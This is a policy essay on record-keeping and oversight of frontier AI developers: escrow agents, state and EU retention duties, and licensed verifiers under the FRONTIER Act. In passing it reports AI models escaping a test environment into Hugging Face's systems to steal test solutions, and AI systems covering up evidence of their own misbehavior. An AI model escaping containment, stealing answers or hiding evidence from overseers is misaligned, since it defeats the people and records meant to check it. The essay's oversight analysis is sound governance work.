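# Escrow agents for AI developers' records: what they would hold, who could open it and how they would be certified

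## What an escrow agent does and why AI developers' records raise the question

An escrow agent is an independent party that holds something for others and releases it only on conditions fixed in advance. House buyers use escrow agents to hold money until a sale closes, and companies use them to hold software. A newer question in AI governance is whether they could also hold the confidential records of companies that build AI systems, so that an auditor, investigator or researcher could open them years later, even if the company objected.

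Software escrow is the simplest example. Suppose a business pays a developer for a custom program. The business can run the program, but repairing it requires the source code, the version that programmers read and edit. If the developer closed, the business would have no way to get the program repaired. The developer therefore gives a copy of the source code to an escrow agent, who passes it to the business only if the developer declares bankruptcy or another event named in the agreement occurs. The developer is the depositor, the source code is the deposit, the business is the requester and the bankruptcy is the release condition. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) reports that businesses use this arrangement widely.

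Escrow differs from the audits, regulatory filings and backups that companies already use. An auditor examines evidence and reaches a conclusion, whereas an escrow agent may keep a file for years without reading it. A filing gives information directly to a regulator, who can act on it the same day. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential reports securely between governments, without anyone holding them back until a condition is met. A backup protects its owner against accidents, but the owner can delete it at will. Public archives are a less clear case. Most open their holdings to everyone, but presidents and judges sometimes deposit papers that stay closed until certain people have died or a number of years has passed, and Ayres and Unkovic count those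 as escrow.

### The records and what they could show

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, produces a great deal of material that outsiders never see. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, drew up detailed tables of what such companies could report to governments. Their tables, with a few additions, give a fair picture of what an escrow agent might hold:

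- Training data and code could show what a model learned from, and whether the developer really filtered out, say, papers on dangerous biology.
- Checkpoints are copies, saved during training, of a model's weights, the numbers that make it behave as it does. They could let an investigator run the model again and find out when a behavior first appeared.
- Evaluation results, with the code and data behind them, could show what the developer knew about a dangerous capability before release.
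- Incident logs, including near misses, could show what happened, in what order, and how the company responded.
- Internal deployment records could show which unreleased models the staff were using, with what permissions and under what safeguards.
- Records of safety decisions could show who approved a release, on what evidence and over whose objections.

### Audit, investigation and research

Auditors are the most obvious users. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts to verify developers' safety and security claims through deep access to non-public information. They write that developers now usually grant such access through private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. They rank audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at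 the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. A deposit made before the audit might help, because the auditor could compare the documents the company presents with those it deposited months earlier.

Voluntary access can work without escrow. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the assessment behind the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The report states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. But this was a pilot with a four-week assessment window, and the companies had good reason to cooperate.

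Investigations after an incident are harder, because by then the company has something to lose. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the solutions to a test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took a week or more to realize that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own logs, so its forensic analysis could count the automated actions, roughly 17,600 over two and a half days. If an incident stays inside a developer's own systems, there may be no logs except the developer's.

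METR responded that outside investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they could also run ablation tests, removing parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so the evidence has to last at least that long. An escrow agent could keep nearly everything the investigators would need except the staff's memories. Incident reports alone would fall far short of that, and current rules do not reliably produce even the underlying evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents without specifying what evidence they must keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) finds existing reporting processes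 insufficient for understanding incidents that involve AI agents, and gives users' prompts as an example of information that would help.

Researchers, the remaining group, rarely need the records quickly, so their release condition could simply be a date. They might want to know how a bad tendency arose in several companies' models, and whether the explanations given at the time still seem correct five years later. Kolt and colleagues would let independent experts see information about risks and safeguards but reserve the details of training for governments, which would rule out much of this research.

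In all these uses, the company under examination also holds the evidence. It may delete the records, alter them or refuse to show them. AI systems might also tamper with them. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of their own misbehavior. A copy held outside the company preserves the records if the originals are later deleted or altered. It overcomes a refusal only if it can be released without the depositor's consent, and it does not help if the deposit was false or incomplete when it arrived.

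*Right to History* (2026), which concerns the logs of AI agents, treats the existence, completeness and integrity of a record as separate guarantees. It proposes, in part, a log that software can add to but not rewrite, with cryptographic fingerprints that expose any later change. Publishing such a fingerprint, known as a hash commitment, makes tampering detectable without revealing the file, but it cannot restore a file that someone has destroyed.

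### How far the theory of information escrows fits

Ayres, a law professor at Yale, and Unkovic, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, set out a general theory of arrangements like software escrow. They define an information escrow as conditional communication through an intermediary. Someone gives an escrow agent information with instructions to release it to particular recipients in particular circumstances. The agent has to be trustworthy, but its job tends to be "largely ministerial" because real schemes try to leave it no discretion.

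Most of Ayres and Unkovic's article concerns allegation escrows, which nobody had yet put into practice. A victim of harassment often stays silent because the first person to complain does so alone. She could instead deposit her complaint with an agent, who would forward it only after, say, two more people had accused the same man. Shared-interest escrows work in a similar way, disclosing an interest only if it is mutual. At Yale in 2004, 773 people entered 5,143 "crushes" into such a database, which produced 856 couples. In a commitment escrow, the depositor hands over something damaging to himself. For example, a Denver addiction clinic had patients write self-incriminating letters, which it would send if they used cocaine again. Posthumous escrows ensure that a disclosure happens even if the depositor dies or has second thoughts. Ayres and Unkovic put software escrow in this last group.

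The theory applies to AI records because developers, too, can have second thoughts. A developer that promises openness in a calm year may feel differently after an accident, and a deposit holds it to the earlier promise. As with the Denver letters, a company that expects its logs to be disclosed after an incident has a reason to be careful beforehand. Developers may also face a version of the lone accuser's problem. Kolt and colleagues note that developers may hesitate to report safety problems without assurance that their competitors will do the same. An agent could in principle hold such reports until two companies had described the same hazard.

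In other respects the theory fits AI developers' records poorly. The victim in the theory wants the authorities to know what happened, and escrow makes it safer to tell them. A company with damaging records usually has no such wish, so a purely voluntary scheme would tend to collect the records of companies with little to hide. Ayres and Unkovic do describe a use for potential wrongdoers, a "defendant's escrow", in which a person who fears a future accusation deposits his own account of events while his memory is fresh. A developer might similarly want proof of what its tests had shown on the day of a release. Ayres and Unkovic concede that a harasser could use such an escrow to manufacture a favorable record, and a company's lawyers could do the same.

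The agent's job would also go beyond following set instructions, and this looks like the largest gap between the theory and its application to company records. Anyone can check whether a firm has filed for bankruptcy, but someone with authority has to judge whether an AI incident was serious enough to open a developer's safety records, and which ones to open.

Escrow for AI developers' records also differs from escrow for settlement offers, which fails if the offers stay sealed. Nebraska once offered litigants an escrow that would reveal their offers only if the two sides' figures overlapped. The parties deposited 252 offers, one case settled, and the state discontinued the program in 2004. An AI developer's deposit that nobody ever opens may still do some good by making deletion pointless, though somebody has to pay to store and guard it.

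### Sealed repositories and trusted intermediaries in AI

Proposals in AI have tended to supply only one part of an escrow scheme. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called for audit trails, which are traceable logs that could run from the first definition of a problem through training to the analysis of accidents. Such trails had strong precedent in safety-critical industries but were still immature in AI. They would create the evidence but leave open who should keep it.

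Three years later, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) proposed "responsive access", also called responsive release. Scientists who make a potentially dangerous discovery would write it up, time-stamp the paper and store it in an encrypted private repository, with a short statement of why they are withholding it. The paper would come out once another team published much the same finding. If nobody did within a set period, the scientists could publish anyway. Robert Hooke inspired the idea by publishing his law of springs as an anagram to claim priority.

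This scheme closely resembles escrow because it has a deposit, a timestamp and a release condition. But its purpose is to slow the spread of dangerous knowledge while preserving the discoverer's credit, whereas an escrow of safety records would exist to guarantee access. Wasil and colleagues also let individual scientists, lab teams or review boards decide whether a rival paper is similar enough to trigger release. They admit that this judgment is subjective. Safety records would raise a more serious problem, because the depositor would control the release of its own records.

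The same year, *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* (Henderson and Prewitt, 2023) used the term "escrow agents" in discussing groups of people who would jointly govern the data they generate. It dealt with the public's data rather than developers' internal records.

Other proposals name an outside recipient. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies promised to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish (quoted in Belfield 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*). A government that reads the details on arrival is receiving a filing, not acting as an escrow agent. But the qualities that Kolt and colleagues look for in government recipients are a useful test for an escrow agent: the ability to protect secrets, technical competence, the capacity to respond, and independence. An agent clearly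 needs to protect secrets and be independent. It needs technical competence only if it has to check what it receives.

Work on treaties between states has given this checking the most attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data center operator handing over the full transcript of a training run, including the model's architecture and data, to a "mutually trusted data center". The trusted center re-runs parts of the training to check whether the results match what the operator reported. Individual chips could also save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, which would give the checker evidence beyond the operator's own account. According to the document, this chip-level logging is one to five years away.

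*ReplayAudit* (2026) tested a related method on actual models. The method seals the records of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and an auditor then replays selected stretches of that training. The experiments used public data and open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. To replay a stretch, the auditor had to see its checkpoints and data batches. Hiding a company's weights and its clients' data during the check remains a goal for a later version. An escrow agent that verified deposits this way would therefore see some of the confidential material it was holding.

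A public authority could also certify escrow agents. The phrase "qualified escrow agent" would suit a holder approved in this way, but it has no settled meaning or clear origin in AI law. No scheme of certified escrow agents for AI developers' records appears to be in force. Among US bills, *The FRONTIER Act* comes closest to such a scheme in the companies it covers. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power used to train its models.

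Working escrow schemes do exist in other fields, for things as unlike as internet domain names and patented microorganisms. Four questions bring out how they differ, and software escrow answers all of them more easily than an AI scheme could:

1. What does the agent hold? In software escrow it is the source code of one program. An AI developer's deposit could be anything from a folder of meeting minutes to the weights of a model and all its training data.
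2. How does anyone know that the deposit is genuine? A programmer can try to build the program from the deposited code. A model is harder: a lab could register a file of pure zeros and faithfully keep it, as *Proof of Retention* observes, unless an auditor ties the file to the real model.
3. Who certifies the agent? Two companies can pick an agent they both trust. The public has a stake in AI safety records but signs no contract, so a certifying body, with the power to approve agents and to strike them off, might have to choose on its behalf.
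4. Who may open the deposit, and when? A software contract can name one requester and a short list of events. AI records have several possible requesters with different claims, and the records do not sort neatly between them. A description of how a developer made its model safer can be safety information and a trade secret at once.

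## Records that AI developers must keep themselves

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to keep certain safety records for a number of years, and let them hold those records themselves. Whether that is good enough depends on which records the laws cover, how long developers must keep them and what happens to a company that loses them.

In the United States, the rules come from three states. California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that December and a full rewrite of it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315,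 became law in July 2026. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place their heaviest duties on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. New York has opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how companies can meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary. Its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page.

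| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Enforceable from August 2026 for new models, August 2027 for older ones |
| What the developer must keep | Text redacted from published documents | Text redacted from published documents | Text redacted from published documents; the full audit report | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards; incident records |
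| For how long | Five years | Five years | Five years; for the audit report, as long as a model is deployed plus five years | Ten years after the model reaches the market; five years for incident records |
| In what form | No set form | No set form | No set form | Written documentation, some of which the developer may compile only on request |
| Who may demand it | The act names nobody | The act names nobody | An independent auditor; state officials may demand only a redacted audit report | The EU's AI Office |
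| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European dates come from *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Article 101 of the AI Act sets the fines and also covers a company that ignores a request for documents or answers it misleadingly.

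The European duties cover much more of a company's records than the American ones. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safety measures. The code's separate transparency chapter also requires providers to keep records for ten years and ensure the integrity of the data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The safety chapter's requirements are looser for the "key decisions" behind a risk assessment. The developer must keep track of these decisions but need not collect them in one place until the AI Office asks, and the code doesn't specify how many years to keep them. This is the weakest duty in the code, and an investigator would have to rely on it to find out who approved a release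 and who objected.

### Redaction and the duty to keep the original

The three state laws share almost the same clause on redaction. A developer may redact a document that the law requires it to publish, such as its safety framework or the transparency report for a new model, where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the developer must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

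This duty covers only the redacted text, not the test results, logs or emails behind it. A developer can also avoid the duty by leaving information out instead of redacting it. Under the laws, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments. If a developer omits an awkward result from a summary, it has redacted nothing and has no duty to keep an original.

The laws do not specify when the five years begin, either, though the natural reading is the date of publication. New York's first version was stricter. CounselStack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* shows that a developer had to keep the unredacted safety protocol, with the dates of every revision, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. For a model deployed for four years, that meant nine years from release. The rewritten law cut the period to five years. Illinois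 uses the longer formula, but only for the audit report.

The state laws also don't list losing or destroying the unredacted text among the failures for which the attorney general may seek a fine. Each law lists not publishing or sending a required document, making false statements about catastrophic risk, not reporting an incident, and breaking the company's own safety framework. Illinois adds failing to have an audit, and in every state the fines apply only to large developers. An attorney general might still be able to seek a fine if a company had promised in its framework to keep such records, since breaking the framework is punishable, but the penalty would then depend on what the company chose to promise.

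Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they comply with the section of the act that contains the retention duty. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, so an honest audit should reveal within about a year that an original is missing. No other US jurisdiction requires such an audit, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026).

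### An invented passage, from 2027 to 2032

Suppose a large developer called Larkfield releases a model in California on March 1, 2027. The draft of its transparency report says: "In 13 of 40 trials the model gave working instructions for growing a dangerous virus. After further training the figure was 3 of 40, and the release committee accepted this." Larkfield blacks out both sentences in the published report and adds a note that it has removed test results to protect public safety, which the rules allow.

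In February 2032 someone uses the model in an attempt to grow the virus, and the state asks Larkfield for the hidden sentences. Larkfield can refuse, because SB 53 requires it to keep the sentences but gives no official the right to read them. The attorney general would need a subpoena or a lawsuit. If the state had asked in April instead, Larkfield could have lawfully deleted the sentences a few weeks earlier.

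Larkfield might agree to help but be unable to find the passage. The safety team may have reorganized twice, and the only copy may be in an encrypted folder whose password only a former employee knows. The law does not require a particular format, a backup or an index, and as explained above, it sets no fine for losing the passage.

Larkfield might instead produce a page that reads "in 3 of 40 trials", with no mention of the earlier 13. The state could not tell whether this was the text from 2027, because nobody outside the company ever had a copy. A hash commitment printed beside the redaction would have exposed the change.

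Even with the genuine passage, the state could not test the claim in it. To check the figure of 3 of 40, an investigator would want the transcripts of the trials, the criteria for a "working" instruction and the checkpoint that Larkfield tested. The duty to retain covers none of these. This seems to me the most serious of the failures, because even perfect care with the redacted text would not fix it.

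In Illinois, an auditor could have read the passage in 2028 and might remember it or describe it in the audit report. But the act lets the developer forbid the auditor to take notes, make copies or remove anything from the premises, so there might still be no copy outside Larkfield. In Europe, the AI Office would have until March 2037 to ask for a detailed description of the evaluation and its results. Larkfield would write that description itself, but a false or missing answer could cost it 3% of its turnover.

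### What regulators already receive in confidence

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report to the state has to include little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

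The definition is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe (defined in the laws as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only under that last category, and a company's lawyers could argue that it didn't qualify there either.

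European incident reports contain much more than American ones. A signatory must make its first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must send a final report with the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. An investigator could do far more with this report, although the developer still selects the evidence.

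Large developers also report to the three states, normally every three months, summarizing any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These may be the most informative filings, since the public cannot examine an unreleased model. Narayan points out that laboratories often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face episode were copies of an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block high-risk hacking.

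All three states exempt the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them by request. Within the agencies, only authorized staff may see the material on internal use. Illinois also exempts any unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that the state receives, though the act does not require developers or auditors to hand them over.

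Narayan's proposal to share these reports over a financial regulators' platform suits New York because the office that receives them is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. New York would also need no new statute, because the RAISE Act lets that office pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". The sharing clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not the summaries. But New York can exempt a shared report only from its own public-records law, not from another state's, so each recipient would need an exemption that covered the report.

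These filings give later investigators a little of what an escrow agent would provide. If Larkfield had told the state in 2027 that the model failed 3 trials in 40, Larkfield could not change the state's copy of that figure in 2032. Copies in several states would be even harder to lose. But the states receive only summaries, and the three acts do not require the agencies to keep them for any set period.

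### Whether penalties would be enough

A legislature could repair the retention duty and leave the records with developers. It could make losing the unredacted text punishable, specify when the five-year retention period begins, give a named official the right to read the original, and require a hash commitment with every redaction. These small amendments would address most of what went wrong at Larkfield.

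Keeping records in-house has advantages. A second copy of a virus-growing protocol, or of a company's trade secrets, is a second target for thieves. A prescriptive rule listing the files that every developer must deposit could also become obsolete within a year or two as training methods change. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

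The modest repair is also politically easier. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed while those closer to existing industry practice became law. Legislators removed third-party checks from drafts of both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, in New York after fierce opposition. A permanent outside holder of records would presumably face at least as much resistance as an auditor who only visits.

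One argument for an outside holder is that a fine cannot bring back a deleted file. A fine also does little to deter a company that would lose more by keeping the file. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and evidence that it knowingly released a dangerous model could cost it far more in court. A larger fine would help, but only if somebody notices the loss, and a regulator who never asks for a passage will never learn that it is gone. A court can order a company to preserve evidence once a dispute has begun, but the order cannot recover records the company has already deleted. A company that has closed down may have neither the records nor the money to pay a fine.

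*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, gives some support to both sides. It defends SB 53's approach, which trusts developers, who have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It also describes the law as a way of generating evidence for future policy. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. They argue for better verification, which need not involve escrow. But claims can be verified years later only if the evidence still exists, and a duty to keep records that lapses after five years and covers only text that developers redact is poorly suited to a law meant to generate evidence.

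Stronger retention duties are probably enough for safety frameworks and transparency reports, because most of the text is public and a hash commitment would expose any later change to the unpublished parts. The argument for an outside holder is much better for raw test results and incident logs, which the company may have a strong motive to lose and nobody else can reconstruct. But the state laws do not require developers to keep these records at all. If legislators appointed an escrow agent without widening that duty, it would hold little beyond the passages redacted from published documents.

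New York might be able to widen the duty first. The RAISE Act lets its new office adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could plausibly use this power to demand fuller evidence about incidents, but a power over reporting may not extend to making developers deposit records with a private agent. A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The FRONTIER Act also relies on licensed outsiders to check developers.

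## Licensed verifiers of AI developers: the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the federal government license private organizations to examine the largest AI developers. It is the closest American proposal to a scheme for certifying escrow agents, because a public official would decide who is independent and competent enough to see a developer's confidential records. But these independent verification organizations (IVOs) would judge developers' safety practices, and any records they kept afterwards would be a by-product of that work.

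The bill has not become law, and its present version probably never will. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, for new language on containing AI models. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee's chair said in September that the bill would no longer advance. The sponsors have since released a revised outline, which had not reached a floor vote by late November. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends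 in January 2027, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill in a House that Democrats will control.

### Which developers would need a verifier

The July text sets three tiers for developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The higher tiers also depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months and including affiliated companies.

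| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by an IVO |

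A developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to enter a tier. A company that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would need no IVO, however dangerous its models were. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte includes the argument that the spending threshold spares smaller innovators needless red tape. That explains the spending threshold better than the revenue threshold, since a company able to spend $10 billion can afford an assessor. The government could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

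### How an organization would gain and lose a license

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licenses and would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the rules. An applicant would submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use to assess a developer;
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them;
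- how it would keep its methods up to date as AI changed;
- any subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work.

To grant the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise.

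The second finding is hard to make because there is no agreed way to weigh a new medicine against a small chance of a pandemic, and because an assessor can recommend safeguards but cannot install them. The Under Secretary might be unable to license anyone, or could license almost any applicant with a well-written plan, depending on how strictly he or she applied the test.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license on finding any of the following:

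- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change in its circumstances compromises its independence.
- Models it verified fall short of acceptable risk mitigation. An IVO can escape this one by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer then failed to make.
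- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other duties under the verification section.

The fourth ground gives an IVO a strong reason to put its warnings in writing, since only its own reports can protect it if a model later fails. A holder of records would need a different test, such as whether it could produce a deposit intact years later, and the bill contains no test of that kind.

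Regulations would set most of the detail of the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. They would have to require IVOs to report their funding sources and how they earn revenue, and to audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill itself bans any financial interest between auditor and developer and any fee that depends on the result. It has no equivalent ban for IVOs, even though the developer chooses its own IVO and would presumably pay it. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, would report every year on whether the IVO market was competitive and independent of the AI industry.

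The regulations would also have to provide a secure way to send assessment reports and other sensitive information to the government, and a way to protect trade secrets when that information is processed. The bill does not set a standard for how an IVO stores those secrets on its own computers. Such a standard would be one of the first requirements for an escrow agent.

### What a verifier could see

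An IVO could request any unredacted materials, records, staff and systems that it reasonably needed, and the developer would have to provide them promptly. Any security rules the developer imposed would have to be narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. By contrast, the developer could forbid the yearly auditor to take notes, make copies or carry anything away, as in Illinois. The bill does not list such restrictions for IVOs, so an IVO would have a better argument for taking copies.

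At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to give its opinion of that answer. If the IVO concluded that new information overturned an earlier finding, it would have to report again within seven days. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

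The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. The federal definition of an incident is broader than the states' and includes loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would fit this definition much better than the states', and an IVO could have started asking OpenAI for logs within days.

Assessors with access on request can get only the records they know to ask for. An IVO licensed next year would have to work at the lower two of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance, relying heavily on what the developer gave it. Its lead assessor would still have to certify that the report omitted no material information, without being able to know whether the company had hidden relevant records.

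An embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a company for a period instead of reading what it sends them, should reduce this problem. Assessors who work alongside the engineers can learn which logs exist and which ones the company left out of its summary. But if they do all their reading on the company's machines, they may leave with little beyond their notes, so a better assessment may not preserve any more of the evidence.

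### What would remain for a later investigator

The FRONTIER Act's record-keeping rule goes well beyond state law. The developer and the IVO would each have to keep an unredacted copy of every assessment report, together with "materials supporting the report", for at least five years after the assessment. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could see all of this on request. The IVO could therefore hold some of a developer's evidence outside the company, and the two officials could open it even if the company objected. This arrangement would cover much of what an escrow agent does, although the words "escrow" and "custody" do not appear in the Act.

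How much evidence the rule would preserve depends on the phrase "materials supporting the report", which the bill leaves undefined. On a natural reading, a later investigator would find the following:

| What the investigator wants | Would anyone have to keep it? |
|---|---|
| The full assessment report | Yes, the developer and the IVO |
| Test results that the report relies on | Probably |
| The checkpoint that the IVO tested | Unclear |
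| Records that the IVO read but did not rely on | Probably not |
| Records that the IVO never requested | No |

An IVO would gather these materials to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate now. An investigator after an accident would also need to know when a behavior first appeared and who knew about it, for example. Suppose an IVO reads 2,000 test transcripts and cites 50 of them in support of its finding. If the first sign of trouble was in one of the other 1,950, the rule would probably not have preserved that transcript. An escrow agent that stored all 2,000 without reading them would be more useful to the investigator, but it would have been no use to the public before the investigation.

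Old evidence would also become more useful as assessment methods improved. If the Under Secretary revoked an IVO's license because its methods had become obsolete, someone would presumably want to repeat its past assessments with better ones, but they could do so only for models whose data and checkpoints still existed.

The bill would have solved part of the problem at Larkfield, the invented developer with the redacted test results. Any developer that redacts a published safety report would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so the government would already have the sentence about 13 failures in 40 trials. The transcripts of those trials would survive only if an IVO had relied on them or Larkfield had chosen to keep them.

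The bill's enforcement has a gap similar to the one in the states. Breaching the verification duties it lists can cost a very large developer up to $1 million a day, but the list omits the duties to keep supporting materials and to show them to officials. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, but that would help only if the files still existed.

Losing its files would be grounds for revoking an IVO's license, but revocation could also end the IVO's duty to keep records. The bill places that duty on IVOs and defines an IVO as an organization that holds a license, so, read literally, the duty would end on the day of revocation. One ground for revocation is that a model the IVO approved has turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. An investigator would then want the files, while the IVO would have reasons to get rid of them, because they could show what it had missed.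 The bill weakens those reasons by making licensed IVOs immune from most lawsuits, but it does not provide for another organization to take over the files. A short amendment could fix this by making the duty outlast the license and naming a successor to hold the records.

The licensing rules could take six months to write, and a very large developer would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. The company could lawfully delete many records in those eighteen months or more. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The IVO's reports would be such records from the first assessment onward, but an assessor studying anything earlier would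 have to rely on what the developer had happened to save.

States might be unable to fill these gaps, because the bill would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. The clause expressly covers requirements to provide model weights, training data or evaluation results for an outside audit. It would very likely also cover a state law that made developers deposit such material with an escrow agent for later audit.

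### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR saw evidence that the public did not when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. With access to the company's internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers accelerate.

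Readers of the public version therefore have METR's conclusion without most of the best evidence for it. They have some reason to trust the conclusion, because METR contradicted its host by saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An opponent of escrow could fairly point out that the public learned something important, and unwelcome to the company, without an escrow agent holding any records.

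But suppose a congressional committee in 2032 wants to know how early Anthropic could have seen the acceleration coming. It could read the published estimate and ask people what they remembered. To check the estimate, it would need the redacted data, and whether it could get that data would depend on what Anthropic had kept and what METR had been allowed to take away. If the FRONTIER Act's five-year rule had applied to this work, the five years would have ended in late 2031.

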